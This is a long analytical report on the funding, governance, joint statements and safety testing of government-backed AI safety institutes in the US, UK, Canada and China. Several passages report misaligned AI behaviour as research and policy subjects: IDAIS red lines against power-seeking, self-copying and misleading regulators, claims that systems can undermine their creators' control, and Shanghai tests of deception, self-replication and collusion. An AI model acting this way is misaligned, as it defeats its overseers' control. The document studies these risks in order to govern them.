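Canada funds AI research through intermediaries. The industry ministry launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Researchers apply to CIFAR, a Toronto charity, to propose their own projects, while the National Research Council, a federal agency, handles projects the government requests. CIFAR also manages the national AI strategy, through which the federal government has funded Mila and two sister institutes since 2017. Mila also receives money from Quebec and from companies, so no single funder can easily deprive it of funding.

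A nonprofit can still belong to the state. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools and has large technology companies as members, is a not-for-profit subsidiary wholly owned by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The agency also funds Singapore's AISI at Nanyang Technological University.

Other governments used existing organizations. Japan put its AISI in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea put its own in a state electronics laboratory. France linked four public bodies under the prime minister's security secretariat without creating a new legal entity. India chose a central hub that works with universities and other partners. These arrangements are quick to set up, and a later government could dismantle them just as quickly.

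### Appointments

In April 2026 the White House removed the new director of CAISI, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

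A minister could not have removed the director of the Turing or Mila without first persuading the board. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment research on models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the office's testing and research continued through the changes in leadership. Removing a director can have little effect on an office's daily work, but a vacancy leaves the office unrepresented in meetings to which the government does not invite staff.

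The British government has used appointments to strengthen its ties to its institute, the UK AISI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Jade Leung was for a time both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Transformer counts links like these as a source of the institute's influence, which seems right, but they would also make it awkward for the institute to publish a finding that embarrassed the prime minister.

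The record names the leaders of the Chinese laboratories but does not show who chose them. The first director in Shanghai was Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, a computer vision company under American sanctions for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. Zhou Bowen, who had spent many years at IBM, succeeded him after his death in late 2023. In October 2024 Elmgren and Guest listed Zhang Hongjiang as BAAI's chairman and Huang Tiejun as its dean. All four men made their careers in research and industry, not in ministries. Their backgrounds are easier to explain if funding, supervision and the Party branch give the state enough control over its laboratories than if it relies on loyal officials at the top.

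### Core funding

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. News reports that put the budget at $10 million leave out the loan, which had a narrower purpose, mainly to help federal agencies adopt AI safely.

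The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). IFP puts the request at $27 million, but Gates runs NIST's budget office, so his figure is the better one. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than a quarter, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding local projects that members of Congress had added. An increase for CAISI alongside that cut is stronger evidence of official favour than the extra $17 million would be on its own.

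CAISI does not have the money yet. The new fiscal year began on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. According to Transformer, members of the House Science Committee tried in June 2026 to put an amount closer to $100 million into a smaller bill, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million.

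IFP estimated the cost of the work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. A minimal version would cost $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request, and doing everything would cost $84 million. Salaries account for much of this. A technical employee near the top of the ordinary federal scale earns about $195,000 and costs roughly $350,000 with overheads, and IFP expects senior researchers would need higher pay than the scale allows.

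The executive can sometimes change CAISI's funding without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 per cent of the account that funds its laboratories, and the Commerce Department has a further fund for one-off expenses. IFP presents these as ways to increase CAISI's funding, but a hostile administration could use much of the same discretion to cut it.

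The UK AISI has far more money than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, and the Associated Press at about eight times $10 million, which both work out to between $80 million and $90 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, without stating over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does.

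The British announcement also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value and can't be used to pay salaries. But a public laboratory that builds its methods around two companies' models also comes to depend on those companies, which is what critics of the first AISIs were worried about.

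In 2024, EPSRC awarded the Turing £100 million over five years, or about £20 million a year in core funding. Some reports wrongly give the £100 million as a yearly sum. The institute also has income from grants and contracts, but most of it pays for specific projects, so a single public funder has great power over a body it doesn't own.

Little reliable information is available about the budgets of Chinese institutes. Elmgren and Guest name the funders of BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory but don't give amounts, and the yearly totals for BAAI in English-language sources are poorly sourced. Outsiders can establish which government funds a laboratory but not whether its safety team is growing, which would be more useful to know.

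| Institute | Legal position | Latest usable figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Private non-enterprise unit | Amount unknown; Beijing and the science ministry pay | 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Amount unknown; Shanghai pays | 2024 |
| CnAISDA | Network of eight institutions | No visible budget or staff of its own | June 2025 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Charity | £100 million over five years in core funding | 2024 |
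| UK AISI | Directorate of a ministry | About $80–90 million a year | 2026 |
| UK AISI, new money | | £120 million, period not stated | October 2026 |
| CAISI | Centre inside NIST | About $15 million, including the loan | Fiscal year 2026 |
| CAISI, request | | $28 million | For fiscal year 2027 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Programme of the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | 2024 |
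| Singapore's AISI | Centre at a university | $37 million to set up the host centre | 2022 |
| EU AI Office | Regulator in the European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | 2024 |

### Mandates and the power to close

CAISI's mandate is unusually specific about foreign countries. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also checks models from "adversary" countries for back doors and malign influence. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and help the United States dominate international standards.

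An office with those instructions can spread American testing methods to other countries, and has reason to, but it has much less room to introduce foreign rules at home. The UK AISI describes its aims more openly, as working with other governments to affect how companies develop AI and to shape global policy. Neither office can block a model's release. Elmgren and Guest think that if any Chinese authority blocked a release on safety grounds, it would probably be the Cyberspace Administration, the country's chief internet censor, which must already review generative AI products before the public can use them. They advised foreign AISIs against working with it.

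A mandate on a web page is also easy to change. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, and the American and British governments have each already rewritten their institute's tasks once. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law. The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre quietly. It also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, on the grounds that a department devoted to commerce may have conflicting priorities on safety.

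Closing a nonprofit takes longer, though a funder can still bring it about. EPSRC could not dissolve the Turing alone, but the trustees would have to shrink it drastically if the core award ended and nobody replaced it. BAAI needs both a supervising state body and official registration, and its founding companies would have little use for a laboratory that had lost the city's support. CnAISDA, by contrast, has no payroll or building, so there is hardly anything to close, and its members could stop using the name without dismissing anyone.

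### Where the documents run out

According to the organisation chart, CAISI answers to the director of NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. No charter or budget would have revealed this request. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Some critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

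Documents are also a poor measure of influence. On paper, CAISI leads the government's unclassified testing of advanced models, and it appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, days before the Commerce Department took the model offline. But Transformer describes that decision as a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders, in which the test results counted for little. The UK AISI has no more legal authority than CAISI, yet it feeds its findings into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In China, Fu Ying promoted CnAISDA in the international press, although she does not appear on its website.

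Self-censorship leaves the least evidence, because a researcher who drops a topic early produces no documents about it. In 2021 Huang Tiejun of BAAI co-wrote one of the most detailed papers in Mandarin on how AI might escape human control. Elmgren and Guest noticed that he did not list BAAI as an affiliation. He may have wanted to avoid associating the institute with a speculative subject, or he may have written the paper in his other role as a professor at Peking University.

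A government can also put pressure on an institute it funds generously. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. That same month, NIST's budget office presented the plan to more than double CAISI's funding.

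## What the published principles and joint statements say

Chinese institutes publish little about their budgets, but since 2019 they have published a good deal about how people should build AI, often with foreign readers in mind. When BAAI issued the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) quoted Zeng Yi, who led the drafting, on a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". Signatures on such a text are good evidence of who accepted its wording and when. Comparing the text with older ones can also show where the wording came from.

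### The principles of 2018 and 2019

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, dated 25 May 2019, consist of fifteen short clauses on research, use and governance. (TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) gives the date as 28 May, but Xinhua reported the story on the 26th.) Tsinghua, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed them on 25 May, and Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The preamble includes the phrase "community of common destiny", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy. Surprisingly for 2019, the last clause encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks, and of superintelligence, which would surpass people.

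Institutes elsewhere were writing similar documents. The Université de Montréal launched the Montreal Declaration in December 2018 after consulting hundreds of citizens and experts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, helped develop it. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for British public servants who design or use AI systems. On 22 May 2019, three days before the Beijing release, 42 governments adopted AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies.

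| Topic | Beijing | Montreal | Turing guide | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Make AI systems more controllable | A person takes the final decision when someone's life, quality of life or reputation is at stake, if time allows | An unbroken chain of human responsibility | Safeguards such as "capacity for human determination"; since 2024, a way to override or retire a harmful system |
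| Long-term risk | Research on AGI and superintelligence | Anticipate harmful uses | Harms from systems of the kind already in use | No clause on AGI |
| Privacy | Respect for privacy; a way to withdraw data | Places free of surveillance; a right to disconnect | Invasion of privacy as one of six harms | Privacy and data protection among human rights |
| Harmony | "Optimizing Symbiosis"; no malicious race | Solidarity between people and generations | Protection of social ties | No equivalent |
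| Development | Rules that suit AI's stage of growth and don't hinder proper use | Limits on AI's environmental cost | Better public services | Inclusive growth; investment in research |

On long-term risk, the Chinese institute went further in 2019 than its British and Canadian counterparts or the OECD's governments. It probably drew on foreign work. In 2018 Zeng and two colleagues had published a comparison of AI principles from many countries, so the drafters knew the literature. The Asilomar AI Principles, a well-known set from a 2017 conference in California, had already called for planning around superintelligence and warned against a race between developers.

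The Beijing AI Principles include their own warning about a race under "Harmony and Cooperation", alongside the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis". Zeng still uses that phrase for a future in which people and AI live well together. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, label risk prevention "passive" and symbiosis "active".

The Beijing and Montreal texts differ most in how they treat the state. The Montreal text tells public institutions not to use AI to promote or discredit any particular idea of the good life. The Beijing text asks for respect for privacy, freedom and rights, but does not mention the state as a user of AI. It also calls for more detailed guidelines in particular fields. *Artificial Intelligence for Children* later provided some for children, again phrased with "should".

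On 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing release, a committee of experts under the science ministry issued eight principles. Its members promised to keep researching "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and to keep AI beneficial to society, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The wording closely resembles BAAI's last clause but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Zeng was also involved in this text, and China Daily quoted him on "the principles we issued today". The resemblance could be an early case of an institute's wording reaching a state document in a milder form, but it is weak evidence that BAAI persuaded anyone, because the two groups shared at least one author and may have been drafting at the same time.

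Even identical wording can be weak evidence that governments share a norm. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, adopted AI principles copied from the OECD's, including a sentence about respect for "human rights and democratic values". Few people would cite this as evidence that the Chinese government's view of democracy had changed.

### What the large comparisons counted

To measure agreement across such texts, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents and coded them by hand for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain. The researchers accepted texts in five European languages and stopped collecting in April 2019, so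 the sample does not include the Beijing Principles, which were published the next month.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents, including the Beijing, Montreal and OECD texts, under eight themes. Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, privacy in 97 per cent, safety and security in 81 per cent and human control in 69 per cent. About a third mentioned long-term effects.

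Both studies count a passing mention the same as a detailed rule, so by this measure the Beijing and Montreal texts agree on privacy. Jobin and colleagues stressed that the 84 documents they reviewed differed over what the principles meant and who should act on them. Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), argued that the vague wording hid real disagreements. He also pointed out that AI developers, unlike doctors, had no shared professional duty and no tested means of enforcing one. In 2023 Nicholas Corrêa and colleagues compared 200 documents and found that transparency was again the most common principle and that almost all of the documents were voluntary.

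### Five joint statements, 2023 to 2026

A series of texts by overlapping groups of authors is a better test than a large mixed sample, because a reader can follow one demand from year to year. In October 2023, Bengio, Andrew Yao, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, convened Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of Track 2 meetings that produce joint statements.

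The Oxford signatories asked governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also wanted red lines that, once crossed, would force the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but their statement did not list them. They asked leading AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The Chinese version of the statement is slightly stricter than the English because it adds that developers need the regulator's approval.

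The group drew up that list in Beijing in March 2024, with BAAI as its local partner. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories wrote that no AI system should unduly seek power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They also wrote that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these things. Some of these lines forbid actions and others forbid abilities, which matters to developers because a model can acquire a forbidden ability in the laboratory before it has harmed anyone. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave a lot of room for argument.

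In Venice in September 2024, the signatories called AI safety a "global public good". Economists use this term for something that benefits every country whether or not it paid, which tempts each to leave the cost to others. The English statement of 2023 had already used the phrase, but the Chinese version used only "common interest" (共同利益). Singer and colleagues report that in July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper on AI safety as a global public good, with Xue Lan as lead drafter. Two months later, the Chinese text from Venice used the economists' term (全球公共产品), which also appears in the headline of Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The idea has passed through so many shared drafts that it is hard to classify as foreign or Chinese.

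IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also proposes that states set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold, but developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training. Countries could enforce the rules by closing their markets to those who broke them. Scientists would meanwhile work on verification methods that let one state check another's claims without seeing its secrets.

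One version of the Venice text calls for research funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. The other, in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, has the earlier target of a third, which had disappeared by 2026.

The July 2025 statement from Shanghai concentrated on deception. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but the signatories now wrote that some existing systems already had the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked developers to prove safety before release and governments to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate the checks. They also wanted investment in systems designed to be safe from the outset. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found that much of the content repeated earlier statements but noted the greater urgency.

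The latest statement came from London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises it, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in both languages. It is mainly about people misusing AI. The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, with biological misuse following soon after. The statement presents loss of control as a later risk. Rival governments can share a fear of criminals and terrorists without agreeing on much else, which may explain part of the change in focus.

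The proposed measures became more specific over these three years, but the London signatories were less strict about cyberattacks than their predecessors. The 2023 signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line shut down at once, and the 2024 signatories counted the ability to mount damaging cyberattacks unaided as a red line. In 2026 the London signatories reported that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, but they did not ask anyone to shut these systems down or use the words "red line". They asked for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delay before wider release, with identity checks on users of the most dangerous models. They also wanted a "legal compact" to fix the thresholds, since they no longer trusted voluntary commitments alone. A delay is probably easier to obtain than a shutdown, and the signatories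 may have adjusted to that, but they still relaxed the demand after models had reached the red line.

### Who signed

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories of the first four statements with their affiliations, some of which were updated later. The table counts each person once. Anyone who lists a government-funded institute is in the first row, even if they also hold a university chair. The table places everyone else by their first current post.

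| Type of institution | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-funded institutes | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| *of these, Chinese* | *3* | *5* | *7* | *8* |
| Universities | 9 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Companies | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and similar | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Governments, international and standards bodies | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No affiliation given | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
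| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

The totals are good to within a name or two. Another list from IDAIS, for example, adds Ya-Qin Zhang at Venice.

Institutes play a much larger part on the Chinese side than on the Western side. Nobody from the UK AISI, its American counterpart or the Alan Turing Institute signed any of the four statements. The only Western signatories in the first row came from Mila and its sister institute in Toronto, and the other Westerners were mostly professors and nonprofit staff. Government employees would probably need permission to sign a list of demands on governments. Yet two people from CAICT, a ministry think tank, signed in Shanghai, the first from CAICT to do so.

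Three of BAAI's leaders signed in Beijing, two in Venice and none in Shanghai. The Shanghai meeting came four months after the United States put BAAI on its Entity List. The sanctions may have kept BAAI's leaders away, but a simpler explanation is that each host tends to invite mostly its own people, and the local partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

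### CnAISDA's text in two languages

The document that CnAISDA shared in Paris contains six proposals. The first is for a global framework centred on the United Nations, with AISIs in an active supporting role. The second concerns misuse, and the third concerns catastrophic and existential risks. The fourth is for scientists, companies and governments to share information, the fifth is for joint technical work on safety, and the sixth is for help to developing countries.

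Much of the wording came from the scientists' statements:

| Earlier statement | CnAISDA in English | CnAISDA in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on safety and governance "is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" (Venice) | Willingness to cooperate on "safety and governance despite geopolitical tensions" | Willingness to cooperate on *development* and safety governance despite tensions |
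| Levers to stem "distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | Ability to curb "proliferation and operation of dangerous models" | Means to stem *distribution* and operation (分发和运营) of dangerous models |
| "Build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines"; set thresholds (Venice) | "Establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines"; set thresholds | *Further* (进一步) establish consensus on risks and red lines; no thresholds |

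These matches are too close to be coincidence. In two places the Chinese is closer than the English to the older statement, so the drafters probably worked from the Chinese versions of those statements, and someone then translated the result back into English. The drafters also had a Chinese word for "threshold" (阈值), which the Oxford signatories had used in 2023 and the London signatories would use again in 2026. Its absence from the Chinese text in Paris is harder to explain as a translation problem.

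So a norm spread in five months from the Venice scientists to a body with the Chinese government's support. But Yao, Xue and Fu Ying had signed in Venice and were also behind CnAISDA, so they were repeating their own position, and the match can't show that they had persuaded anyone else. It does show what they thought they could say with official backing. They kept the reference to existential risk, in Chinese as well as English, but left out registration, audits, safety cases, market access and spending targets. None of their six proposals puts a specific duty on a developer.

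Other parts of the text have an official source. The passage on terrorists, extremist forces and organised crime closely follows the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024). So does the English phrase about manipulating public opinion, although the Chinese version mentions only making and spreading false information. Giving the UN a central role is also Chinese policy. In Venice the scientists had proposed an international body for AI safety authorities without mentioning the UN. (The UN has since taken up part of that role. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.) Acharya's term "localisation" fits this document well, because its drafters combined the scientists' sentences with phrases that Chinese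 officials had already approved.

The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders stressed safety to foreign audiences and kept development first at home. That is plausible, but the English word order isn't consistent. A slide Zeng showed at the UN in September 2024 used "Development and Safety", and so did Tsinghua's English notice of the Paris launch. Either the founders hadn't settled on a strategy or not everyone followed it.

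### Whether the texts are cheap talk

Most of these texts are what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Some experimental evidence suggests that such texts don't change behaviour even among people who have just read them. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from their work. Participants who had first been shown the code of ethics of the main American computing association did not answer significantly differently from the others.

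The organisers of the dialogues offer evidence of influence, but they are interested parties. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the press release *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the convenors, said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations, but he did not name any regulation.

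Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, which calls on developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety. His signature carries more weight because his own company would have to fund that spending, and Zhipu's accounts would be a fair test of how serious he was. Some Chinese scholars share the sceptics' impatience with good intentions. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong calls for mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile.

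Defenders of the texts reply that a shared vocabulary is useful even if nobody means it yet, because people who write rules later will use words that already have approval. A good precedent is the Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union signed in 1975 mainly because it recognised Europe's borders. The human rights clauses were not legally binding, but within a year dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to record breaches of them. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that movements of this kind helped to end Communist rule. China leaves little room for such groups, so the vocabulary would have to work through officials and drafting committees there.

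The history of "thresholds" gives this reply some support. In May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union, without China, agreed in Seoul to work out shared risk thresholds, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. That July, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. The Venice scientists paired early-warning thresholds with red lines in September, and Zhou's laboratory built its 2025 risk framework around a similar pair. The terms moved back and forth between these groups, and the laboratory eventually measured models against them. "Red lines" also appears in a UN agency's report, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but only as a proposal attributed to Zhang and to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, both IDAIS signatories.

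The largest gain for this vocabulary came in July 2026, when Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the American nonprofit MIRI. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) likewise calls for AI to always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies Xi's remark as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though its contributors were unsure whether he meant the same thing by the term as the IDAIS scientists. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" more broadly, to include the survival of human judgement and power in a society full of AI.

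## Which safety research and tests the institutes carry out

Many signatories of these statements work at institutes that could do what the statements ask for. Institutes can test how close models come to most of the five red lines the scientists drew in Beijing in March 2024, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Several institutes in China, Britain and the United States now run such tests, though they differ in which models they test and how much they publish.

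### Counting the papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has the broadest count of safety research, covering English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. American organisations had at least one author on 11,829 of them, about 21 per cent of the world total, and Chinese organisations on 6,772, or 12 per cent. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the period and American output by 66 per cent. Some articles don't show where their authors work, so both countries' shares are probably too low.

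| | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 313 | 13% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% |

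About one in seven Chinese AI safety articles is highly cited, roughly the same share as in the United States, so these figures don't support the criticism sometimes made of Chinese research, that it is high in volume and low in quality. Tsinghua ranks second to Carnegie Mellon in total output and first in highly cited articles. But Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles average 366 citations each and Tsinghua's 163, so ranking the two by that average would put Carnegie Mellon ahead.

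An older analysis, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, ranked Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top. Tsinghua, in fifth place, was the only non-American institution in the top ten. According to ETO's summary, safety made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research, although the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

The definition of "safety" makes more difference than any of this. ETO's category holds roughly 56,000 articles, so it must include much ordinary work on making AI systems reliable. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted only technical papers on the safety of frontier AI. It found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the previous half-year, or about 180 a year, whereas ETO's Chinese total works out at more than 1,100 a year. Eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of the papers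 in Concordia's count. A broad definition therefore favours universities with large engineering departments over the few specialist groups that a narrow one favours.

Neither count is a good measure of government-funded institutes. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Mila, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AISI are missing from ETO's top ten. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is on the list, but it has more than a hundred institutes, and only one belongs to CnAISDA. The institutes also publish much of their safety work as test reports, web pages and software, which article counts mostly leave out.

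### Shanghai's tests for frontier risks

The most detailed public tests by a Chinese institute are in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies the framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The researchers tested 18 models: nine American, eight Chinese and one French. For each danger, they asked where someone might use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. They used the answers to set a red line for each danger and a yellow line as an early warning.

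The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model as usual if they keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Developers should suspend the development or release of a red model until they have reduced the risk.

The tests cover four of the five dangers on the scientists' list. The laboratory has no separate test for power-seeking, but it added tests for persuasion and for collusion between AI agents. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas with tests of 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American.

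| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model past the yellow line | 17 new attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models possibly past the yellow line | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models persuade much better than older ones |
| Deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Flawed examples making up 1–5% of training data can make a model dishonest on other subjects |
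| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Agents can pick up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenario in which the agent faces repeated termination |
| Collusion | No rating | None |

The laboratory's main finding in 2025 was that no model had crossed a red line, but the researchers wrote that existing cyberattack tests were not comprehensive or realistic enough to judge the red line for that risk. They set warning scores on two hacking tests, and every model stayed on the safe side of both. Even so, they wrote that they could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow line.

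These results are also old for this field. In mid-2025 the best model solved 42 per cent of the tasks in PACEbench, the laboratory's test of how well models hack on their own, and no model could complete an attack across two linked networks. Less than a year later, the scientists in London reported that frontier models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system.

Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. One training method reduced by up to 62 per cent how far persuasion shifted a model's opinions, without making the model less capable. Reminding an agent to be safe gave only superficial protection. The researchers followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking part did not necessarily make an agent less safe.

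The framework reached version 2.0 in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The team came from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, which releases such models. They argue that warning levels should be stricter for open-weight models, because a developer can't monitor a downloaded model or take it back.

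They leave out loss of control, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is odd because the same document describes open release as irreversible. If a model began to act outside human control, a company could switch off its own service but not every downloaded copy.

The wider safety programme in Shanghai is called AI45, after the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should advance together, as on a 45-degree line. According to its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, AI45Lab's open tools include DeepSafe, which combines more than 25 sets of safety tests, and DeepScan, which helps diagnose the causes of failures. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a much larger platform that mostly measures capability. The tests in the 2025 report used OpenCompass for coding, reasoning and mathematics, and Britain's Inspect software for biology and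 chemistry.

### Severe risks and content control in Beijing

The Beijing institutes work more on what to test for. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Paul Triolo says that Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure, while Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance define the risks.

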